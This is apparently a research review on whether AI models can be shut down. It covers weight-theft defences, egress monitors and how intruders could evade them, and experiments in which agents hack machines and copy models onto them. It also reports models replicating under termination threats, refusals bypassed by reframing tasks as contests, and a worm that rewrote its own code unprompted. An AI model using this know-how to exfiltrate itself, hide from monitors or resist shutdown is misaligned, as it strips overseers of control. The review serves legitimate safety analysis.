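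These limits are hard to combine with a public service. A yearly cap of 5 per cent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes, or about 137 megabytes a day. Ten pages of text is about 30 kilobytes, so if each user reads ten pages a day, the cap allows only about 4,500 users. Commercial providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. A developer could serve more people by opening more sites, each with its own cap, but an intruder in several sites could take a different part of the file from each, so the caps have to be added together to work out how much could be stolen.

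RAND's experts argued more heatedly about output limits than about most things. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very damaging to that work. They may have been picturing different uses. A model that a company keeps for its own research can run under a strict cap, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They would put the weights in isolated "enclaves" with a hardware limit on how much data can leave, and save bandwidth by, for instance, removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

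### How far thieves could compress the weights

Developers rarely compress a model more than fourfold, because the compressed model still has to run fast. A thief can compress it further, because the stolen file doesn't have to run until someone repairs it. In a January 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues studied how much this helps a thief by compressing models more than usual and then restoring them with some further training.

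The paper's best-supported result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The model was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and, after the repair, lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The repair used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

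The evidence for larger models is weaker. At about 1.5 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model scored 48.5% on the exam, compared with 34% for the best existing method and 25% for guessing. The model had received much less repair training, so it might have recovered further with more. The often-quoted possibility of 160-fold compression concerns Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues inferred that this model might survive such compression because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but that closeness does not show whether the model would still work.

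It is also unclear how well the result carries over to today's frontier models. If a developer already stores its weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file only about 3.5-fold. Still, a developer setting an egress limit has to allow for the best compression anyone might find during the model's life.

Compression also makes theft harder to detect, because the thief finishes sooner. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief who needs 180 days has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes 11 days, and the thief's chance rises to about 89%.

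Their scenario assumes that an attacker has already taken over the server and can read the unencrypted weights, and it leaves out hardware protections, so these numbers apply after most of the defences have failed. They also tried three defences on the model itself: making the weights harder to compress, changing them regularly so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, and hiding a watermark in them. They found the watermark the most promising because it adds little overhead and is fairly robust. But a watermark only helps trace a stolen copy once it has been found, and doesn't prevent the theft.

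### Checking what the model sends out

A server that answers users has to send out data, so an intruder who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to reduce how much can leak this way by repeating some of the server's work on a second server that the intruder does not control.

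A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server that has the same prompt and seed should therefore choose nearly the same tokens. Rounding differences between computers cause a few mismatches, so an intruder who wants to avoid notice can hide data only in changes that could pass for these mismatches. Rechecking a finished answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can process all of its tokens at once.

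On a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen, the largest of the four models tested, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel usable. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that for a 1-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day, the check would extend a theft from about one day to more than 200. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold first, the theft would take about 12 days.

The paper gives the rate of false alarms as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another, a big difference for a service that handles millions of requests. It also states that the method offers no protection if the model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, because the trusted server would then produce the same answer and flag nothing. A model might exfiltrate itself this way if it first found a tool or an accomplice that let it read its weights.

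Rinberg and colleagues think a leak that takes months or years may be harmless, because the stolen model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That is a fair commercial judgement, but an outdated model can still be dangerous. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if someone can use a stolen model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that the company has a more capable one a few months later. A developer that wants to be able to shut a model down therefore has to keep the full weights from leaking for as long as the model remains dangerous.

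The newest test of output checking gives less encouraging results for the 2025 method but shows a way to improve it. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 1%. They tested it on four open-weight models against two kinds of simulated intruder.

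The monitor caught every simulated intruder who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It reliably caught intruders who knew the seed on only two of the four models, and only when they leaked data at the higher rates tested. On the other two models, it almost never caught them within 250 answers. Both of those models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, as do many large models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that the design is the cause.

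On the same data, the 2025 method missed every intruder without the seed and raised an alarm on every honest stream it was compared with. This may be partly because the 2025 paper didn't specify when a series of suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm, so the researchers who tested the method had to choose their own rule.

Even the undetected leaks were very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, about the fastest rate that the monitor missed completely, leaking a terabyte would take around 260 trillion tokens of output, or 16 trillion after 16-fold compression. An intruder would need a large share of a major provider's traffic to finish in a reasonable time. But a password is only a few dozen bytes long, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still get out. A stolen password might then give an intruder an easier way to reach the weights.

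### Making room for tighter limits

A developer can also lower the cap if legitimate answers take up less space. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then compressed the result with the help of a language model. This cut the text to about 3% of its original size. For the same number of users, the cap could then be about 30 times lower, and stealing the weights would take about 30 times as long. Alternatively, the developer could keep the same cap and serve about 150,000 users instead of the 4,500 in the earlier calculation.

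A much more extreme method is based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area, Claude Haiku 4.5, drafts an answer and asks the large model inside, Claude Opus 4.5, ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers each with a single bit. Among problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier tests but only 7% to 38% on harder ones.

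Much of the gain seems to have come from Haiku reconsidering its answers. When Haiku answered its own questions, it fixed 19% of its failures on a set of school maths problems, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On a set of competition problems, it fixed 11% alone and 7% with Opus's help. So ten bits can't replace a strong model's full answer on difficult work, which is mostly what people want a strong model for. Brief rewriting looks more useful for now, although it takes extra computing and only helps with text. Voice and video take far more bandwidth, so a service that offers them would need much looser limits.

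### Where the leading developers stand

Outsiders rely mostly on what companies choose to publish about their security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is not the same as having its weights, but the breach still gives some reason to doubt the company's security.

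The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. The hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and reached several US government departments, had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them.

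Anthropic has made more detailed promises than most, but has also weakened them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate security and other safeguards. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations include security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in creating new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections and to fund ambitious research on security. When it introduced those protections in May 2025, it said they included early limits on outgoing bandwidth.

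GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. This argument may be right about the overall risk from AI, but a competitor's poor security doesn't affect whether Anthropic can shut down its own models.

The same problem affects Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google recommends security levels for dangerous capabilities, but it may also judge its security adequate if its protections match those that others apply to similar models. The April version introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the previous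 version, from September 2025, reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers.

OpenAI and Meta have been less specific. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities but doesn't tie it to one of RAND's levels. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves it a lot of room to decide that a measure costs too much.

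European law goes further than these voluntary policies. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Companies that sign the code of practice, which details how to comply, commit to stating which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include at least non-state outsiders and insiders, which is close to SL3. Under the code, a model that copies itself out counts as an insider threat. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which METR notes the code defines as going beyond best practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act's requirement still applies to it.

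### Work towards SL5

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not mean either company has endorsed it. The team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

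The attackers in the standard are the equivalent of 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. To withstand them, a developer would disconnect its research network from the internet and keep each weight enclave in a single building. It would have to use encrypted disks for any transfer too large for the bandwidth cap. These restrictions could make it very difficult to train a model across several sites, a problem that Thiergart and colleagues list as unsolved.

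Other gaps are outside the developers' control. Current AI chips can keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, but the chips' makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Private companies may not be able to vet their staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can. In 2025, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed a national programme to reach SL5. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, describes securing weights against the strongest attackers as "one of the hardest problems in AI security" and calls for more work on hardware-based protection.

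### Why security has to hold from the first day

A developer that improves its security after someone has copied the weights protects only its future models and its own remaining copies. If a thief took a model in 2027, reaching SL5 in 2029 would not affect the stolen copy. Most security failures can be repaired to some extent. A bank, for example, can fix a weakness, reverse some of the payments and issue new cards.

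Strong security has to start before the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. Training produces usable snapshots of the weights long before it ends, and the most serious tests often come near the end or afterwards. A company that waits for a worrying test result before tightening security has already left those snapshots exposed under weaker protection. Even a six-month switch to higher security, the SL5 Task Force's goal, would leave a model at the lower level for half a year unless the company made the switch before training began.

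The protection also has to last. If the chance of theft stays at 5% a year, the chance that someone steals a copy within five years is about 23%. Every stored copy, including an archived one, adds to the risk for as long as it exists.

Improving weight security after a theft is still useful. It can prevent a second theft by someone worse than the first thief, and it protects newer models, which are probably more capable.

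Weight security doesn't help with shutdown once a developer has released an open-weight model. RAND leaves such models out of its report because securing particular copies no longer has any value, and the EU code ends its security duties for a model when anyone can download the weights. Security still matters before the release because it lets the developer decide whether to publish the weights. Google's framework allows a release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

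## What experiments show about models copying themselves

If a copy of a model's weights gets out, shutdown becomes harder when the model can self-replicate, meaning that it can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The authorities have only one machine to find if the stolen file stays on one server, but a model that can self-replicate could be on several more by the time they find the first.

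Researchers have been testing whether AI models can copy themselves since at least 2023, and success rates have risen quickly. But the tests differ widely in what the model copied and how much help it had. In several of the best-known tests, the model was installing a different model rather than copying itself.

### Ability and inclination

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish between whether a model can replicate and whether it would try. Nearly all the tests measure only whether it can, because the researchers tell the model to make the copy. Even a score of 100% on such a test would not show that a model would copy itself unasked.

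Air and colleagues report that success on replication tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also report that no model in the institute's evaluations tried to replicate spontaneously. Staged tests of whether models copy weights out have found higher rates under some conditions, but these results are subject to the same doubts as other staged tests.

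Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested inclination more directly in 2025. They gave models access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers whose software starts and stops copies of programs as demand changes, and put them under pressures such as a threat of termination. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate. But starting extra copies is a normal part of running a busy service on a cluster, which makes it harder to tell replication from diligent work. The unwanted copies also had not escaped, because whoever runs the cluster can stop every copy on it.

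A model may also copy itself because a person tells it to. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and then order it to spread, so its ability to copy itself matters more than its inclination. Inclination matters more for a closed model that its developer still controls, because the developer can refuse service to a person who asks for a self-copying program.

### Early tests on machines the model could already use

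Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran some of the best-known early tests, in two studies. The second tested 32 AI systems (each a model plus its harness), and 11 produced a working copy of themselves. One of the successful models, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 70% of trials, according to Air and colleagues.

The models in these studies already had access to the place where the copy would go. They had to find their own files, copy them and run the copy, which took about 30 ordinary command-line steps in the first study. The results showed that a fairly small open-weight model could install a copy of itself. The studies did not test whether a model could get hold of another computer, which is the step that would make replication hard to stop.

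In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a test suite that breaks replication into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computers, getting the model's weights out of the system that holds them, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The suite contains 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of those families.

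That score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of passing. This is a fair measure for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the chances of an agent whose first failure sets off an alarm.

Black and colleagues at UK AISI found that models did well at tasks such as navigating the websites of cloud computing providers, but struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep their access. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

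UK AISI also cautioned that a model that passes a test of each component might still fail at the whole task. A model that is 90% reliable at each of ten steps completes all ten only about 35% of the time. Finding out whether a model could do the whole task therefore required testing the full sequence in a single run.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI agents could copy a model to another machine. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine through a flaw in a website, gain control of that machine, copy over a model and its harness, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The team carried out more than 1,000 runs, with 22 versions of the instructions.

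The table gives the results for the first target machine.

| Model in charge | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
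| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied another model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than themselves. Their own weights were on their developers' servers, out of reach, so the researchers put Qwen's weights, a file of about 119 gigabytes, on each agent's machine. All 29 working copies that Opus 4.6 produced were copies of Qwen. Only the last four rows of the table show a model copying its own weights.

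If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.6 halfway through a run, the agent would have stopped, but any Qwen copies it had already started would have kept running with the instructions it gave them. Air and colleagues used the closed models mainly to estimate how well open-weight models will do once they catch up. The 81% figure is good evidence for that, but not for whether Claude could survive a shutdown by Anthropic, because the test skipped the step that the developer's security is meant to prevent.

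The percentages come from small samples. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. But Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36, a difference far too large to be luck.

Excluding refusals makes sense in a measure of ability, but it changes some figures a lot. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate over all runs is 15%. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. It often refused on the grounds that the access was unauthorised, and the researchers could avoid this by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

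### Where the attempts failed

The older models took control of the target machine but usually failed to install a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights across in only 8 and ended with a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 also gained control in all 37 of its runs. It copied the weights in 32 and started the software in 26, but only 6 of the copies responded. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and ended with a working copy in 29.

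Almost all of Claude's improvement over those nine months was in moving a very large file and making the software around it work. Developers train models to do this kind of work because customers pay for it. It would be difficult to limit models' ability to replicate without also making them worse at running ordinary servers.

The Qwen models had more trouble breaking in. Qwen3.6-27B got the password in 28 of 48 runs and copied its weights in 27 of those 28. Qwen3.5-122B usually failed midway through the task, when it had to hand the copying to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to overfull working memory and transfers that timed out. They hadn't tuned the harness for any of the open-weight models, and doing so could probably raise the success rates without changing the weights.

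### Copies that make copies

Replication continues only if each new copy can repeat the process. The Palisade team first tested this in stages. After a successful run, they saved the state of the machine the agent had set up and used it as the starting point for an attack on another target. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, again excluding refusals.

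At those rates, an agent that gets one attempt at each of three targets has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06) of getting through all three. An agent that can keep trying would do much better, but copying was still unreliable with this model.

Qwen3.6-27B then copied itself in an unbroken chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the first copy a single instruction and did not intervene after that. Each copy found a different flaw in the next machine, moved its weights and harness there, and passed on the original instruction. Making the three new copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have carried on. This was a single demonstration, so a success rate can't be estimated from it.

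In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded Qwen's publicly available weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the previous machine, though the researchers had not hinted that they could. Opus 4.6 did this most often. A copy of an open-weight model can therefore spread by sending only a few instructions to each new machine, as long as the public download stays available, while an escaped copy of a closed model would have to transfer all its weights.

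The targets were deliberately easy. Each website had one simple flaw and no defensive software. Each exposed a password that gave access to the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The agent had its target's address, and the target already had GPUs with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find vulnerable real servers with suitable GPUs, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

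Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the trajectory the new part. That seems right, because a 6% success rate on easy targets would be no reason to worry about shutdown if it had stayed at 6%.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, exploit a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop them by repairing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

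Researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released a worm in an isolated network built to resemble a company's. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. It had no advance knowledge of the network, and it ran for seven days without human help in each of 15 trials.

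On average, the model identified the flaw in 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The model also gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with flaws that became public after its training ended, because it could look up published advisories and act on them.

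Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and in most of the failures the worm chose the right method but wrote faulty code. It did well overall because when one copy stopped trying to take over a machine, another tried a different approach later. In a real company, repeated failures would give the security team more chances to notice the worm, but this network had no antivirus or other active defences, and every machine had at least one flaw the worm could use.

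Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the other 28, the worm installed only its harness, which sent queries to a model running elsewhere. A defender who found and shut down the machines running the model could have left most of the copies without a model to direct them. But Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to another GPU machine if one went down, so the defender would have to find all of them, including any outside the company.

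In the main trials, every copy of the worm, even those on the five GPU machines, used a model running on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers operated, because the team had too few GPUs to run many networks at once. The researchers could have stopped the whole worm by switching off the pool. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up its own working model and launched a copy in 69% of 32 attempts. Together, these results make a self-sustaining worm look feasible, though the worm spread across the full network in the main trials and ran its own model only in the separate test.

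The researchers also built special tools for installing the worm's software, because the model kept making errors when it did this on its own. With these tools, the worm launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Most models in Palisade's tests had a much lower success rate, but they had to move and start an entire model, while the worm usually had to move only its own program.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, without being instructed to. The researchers therefore did not trust its logs and checked the machines directly. They also put all their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it. An off switch built into an AI agent's own software would likewise be unreliable, because an agent that can edit its program can remove the switch, even by accident.

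### Small models on cheap devices

The hardware these tests required limits replication, because few people have a data-centre GPU at home. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which investigated whether models could replicate without such a GPU. They ran several experiments, each on a different part of the problem, and concluded that small models may be only months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes.

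In one experiment, researchers divided a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights among 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model worked, though slowly. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a task that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three days. The researchers divided and installed the model themselves, so the experiment tested only the hardware and the model did not copy itself.

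Another experiment tested whether a small model could install a model on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the research.

The researchers also let the model leave notes from failed attempts for use in later ones. The success rate for installation rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations, with no change to the weights. Access to a much stronger model for advice did not help, apparently because the small model could not come up with useful questions. A population of copies could thus become better at spreading by keeping good notes, although a person or a copy would have to transfer the notes between devices.

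The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to find the other machines, copy the necessary files to them, start a model on each and continue from there. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. None of the smaller open-weight models completed the whole cycle, though they could do many of the steps.

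In this experiment too, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server. Llama 3.1 8B is almost certainly too weak to have directed the next round of copying, so switching off the server would have stopped the spread, though Llama would have remained on the eight devices.

Zhou and Freeman think people would struggle to stop a replicator made of small models, since switching off any one machine would leave the others running. They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. According to 量子位, they calculated what such a program could do with the two million devices that the criminal network Kimwolf had infected at its peak. The devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 high-end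 data-centre GPUs. Renting those GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost $120 an hour.

### The dispute over the October experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion the next day. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had been told to spread, and that the target devices required no login. According to Nolan, Kurtzer wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that it had still failed to demonstrate the headline claim.

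The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, was more sympathetic and took the research as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

As Kurtzer says, nobody has shown a small model spreading itself across household devices, and the Anthropic post does not claim otherwise. It says that the open port makes the results an upper bound, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the post's sentence "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's complaint that the programs were told to spread is weaker, because a test of ability has to give the model the task, and a criminal who released a worm would give it the same instruction.

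The forecast is easier to criticise than the experiments. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, though they call this estimate rough. A small model at that level could pass a test from which some security steps had been removed (Reuters, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, 2026). It would still have to get into real devices and work with copies on a dozen others to have enough memory to run, so "months away" looks too soon.

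A small test by Saxton gives some idea of what a single cheap device can run today. Saxton put a model with one billion weights on the home computer that controls the lights, which has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as one of Anthropic's TV boxes. When given a list of three devices it was allowed to control, the model tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One test proves little, but replication takes many correct steps in a row, and models of this size still make mistakes in very short tasks.

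### From test networks to the open internet

The evidence for self-replication is strongest for small and medium-sized open-weight models. Their developers had already lost the power to shut them down everywhere, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy. Replication makes shutdown harder still, since copies could spread to the machines of people who never chose to download the model. Even if every user agreed to delete their own copy, others could remain.

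Most of the models that developers can still shut down are much larger than the one Palisade's agents moved. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model that size would take up 10 terabytes, 84 times as much as Palisade's, and it would need well over a hundred GPUs working together. Few machines on the internet could host it, and the owner of a cluster that size would probably notice if it stopped doing its normal work. No published experiment has tested replication at anything near this scale.

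Air and colleagues accept that a leading model acting on its own would face these extra barriers, but expect them to weaken. A capable agent could move to a different model that is easier to run, or train a small model to imitate itself. Either would put its instructions out of the developer's reach, though it is unclear whether the AI would regard the result as its own survival.

Critics also argue that replication is easy to detect. Security software can pick up a transfer of 119 gigabytes, a new program that occupies every GPU and a scan of the surrounding network. On a TV box, even a few gigabytes of unexpected traffic would stand out. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that the agents they tested moved the files in several ways, so there was no single pattern to look for.

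The objection that the targets were too easy has become weaker since May, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with real defences, in July. Those agents weren't trying to copy a model. Palisade's agents were, but they faced hardly any defences. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a current model couldn't get past real defences and copy a model in the same attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out in February and March 2026. Zhou and Freeman found that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete their simplified test.

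As these abilities grew, Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds that do, as Air and colleagues recount. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. One argument for these changes is that replication does harm mainly in combination with other abilities that the companies still track, such as hacking. But as a result, neither company has promised to hold back a model because it can copy itself.

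Anthropic's researchers recommend making devices harder to infect, but they do not expect that to be enough. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), they also call for preparing for a world in which self-copying AI models "are here to stay".

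## Whether escaped copies could be found and switched off

Models that copy themselves will persist only if new copies appear at least as fast as people can find and stop the old ones. Unlike a stored file, a running copy needs processors and electricity, which somebody has to pay for or steal, and both paying and stealing leave traces.

### What a running copy needs

The models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting GPUs at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller models, which need one data-centre GPU, and $5 to $8 an hour for the model with 122 billion weights, which needs two.

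A copy could try to earn this through legal online work, but crime may pay better. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that a ransomware gang of ten people takes in about $2.1 million a year from 200 attacks, 6.4% of which succeed, with each success bringing in about $165,000. Global ransom payments came to $813 million in 2024. Business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get an employee to send them money, caused losses of $2.9 billion in 2023, according to *Small models, big threats* (2026).

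The table shows roughly how many copies these incomes could keep running around the clock if all the money went on rent. It uses the middle of each price range, and $3 per GPU-hour for the largest model.

| Size of model | GPUs per copy | Rent per copy per year | Copies on one gang's income ($2.1 million) | Copies on 5% of email fraud ($145 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 35 billion weights | 1 | $13,000 | 160 | 11,000 |
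| 122 billion weights | 2 | $57,000 | 37 | 2,500 |
| 1 trillion weights | 32 | $841,000 | 2 | 170 |

Guan and colleagues point out that an attacker pays no rent to run a copy on a hacked machine, so each new infection costs almost nothing. But the owner of an expensive GPU is likely to notice when someone else is using it.

A small copy's electricity use would rarely reveal it. A server with eight data-centre GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a copy that needs one GPU uses about as much power as an electric heater. The 32-GPU copy uses about 40 kilowatts, which would be unusual in a flat but normal in an office building or a data centre.

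A copy is harder to hide if it has to earn money to keep running. Renting servers leaves payment records, and fraud leaves victims who complain to the police. A copy can lower the risk of being found by doing less, but then it earns less and can pay for fewer new copies.

### METR's threat model

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examined whether AI agents that nobody controls could earn money, get hardware and avoid being shut down. They assumed that model weights had already got out through theft or open release. They found no decisive barrier to these agents multiplying until together they could do the work of thousands or even millions of human professionals.

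One estimate is that AI agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Reported losses in 2023 were $2.9 billion, 5% of which is $145 million, but many frauds go unreported. Either sum would pay for thousands of copies of a small model. It is less clear that the agents could win 5% of the market, because human criminals also use AI and already have accomplices and bank accounts.

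An AI agent is not a legal person, which might stop it from buying or renting GPUs in its own name. METR thought agents could use shell companies to get around basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference.

The agents could spread themselves over many small clusters. After talking to experts, METR concluded that if the agents competently used known methods of staying anonymous, they could probably hide most of these clusters, which would make it impractical for the authorities to shut them all down.

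Whether escaped copies could stay hidden would depend a lot on how competently they operated. Ross Ulbricht ran the Silk Road drug market behind strong anonymity software for more than two years, and investigators identified him partly because an early forum post gave his own email address. To survive, a population of agents would have to keep avoiding such mistakes. But if the agents were split into well-separated clusters, one mistake would expose only one cluster.

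The authors disagreed about how large a rogue population would become. METR did not prioritize this threat at the time, but it kept testing some of the abilities the threat depends on, such as working autonomously and adapting to obstacles, because these could also add to other risks.

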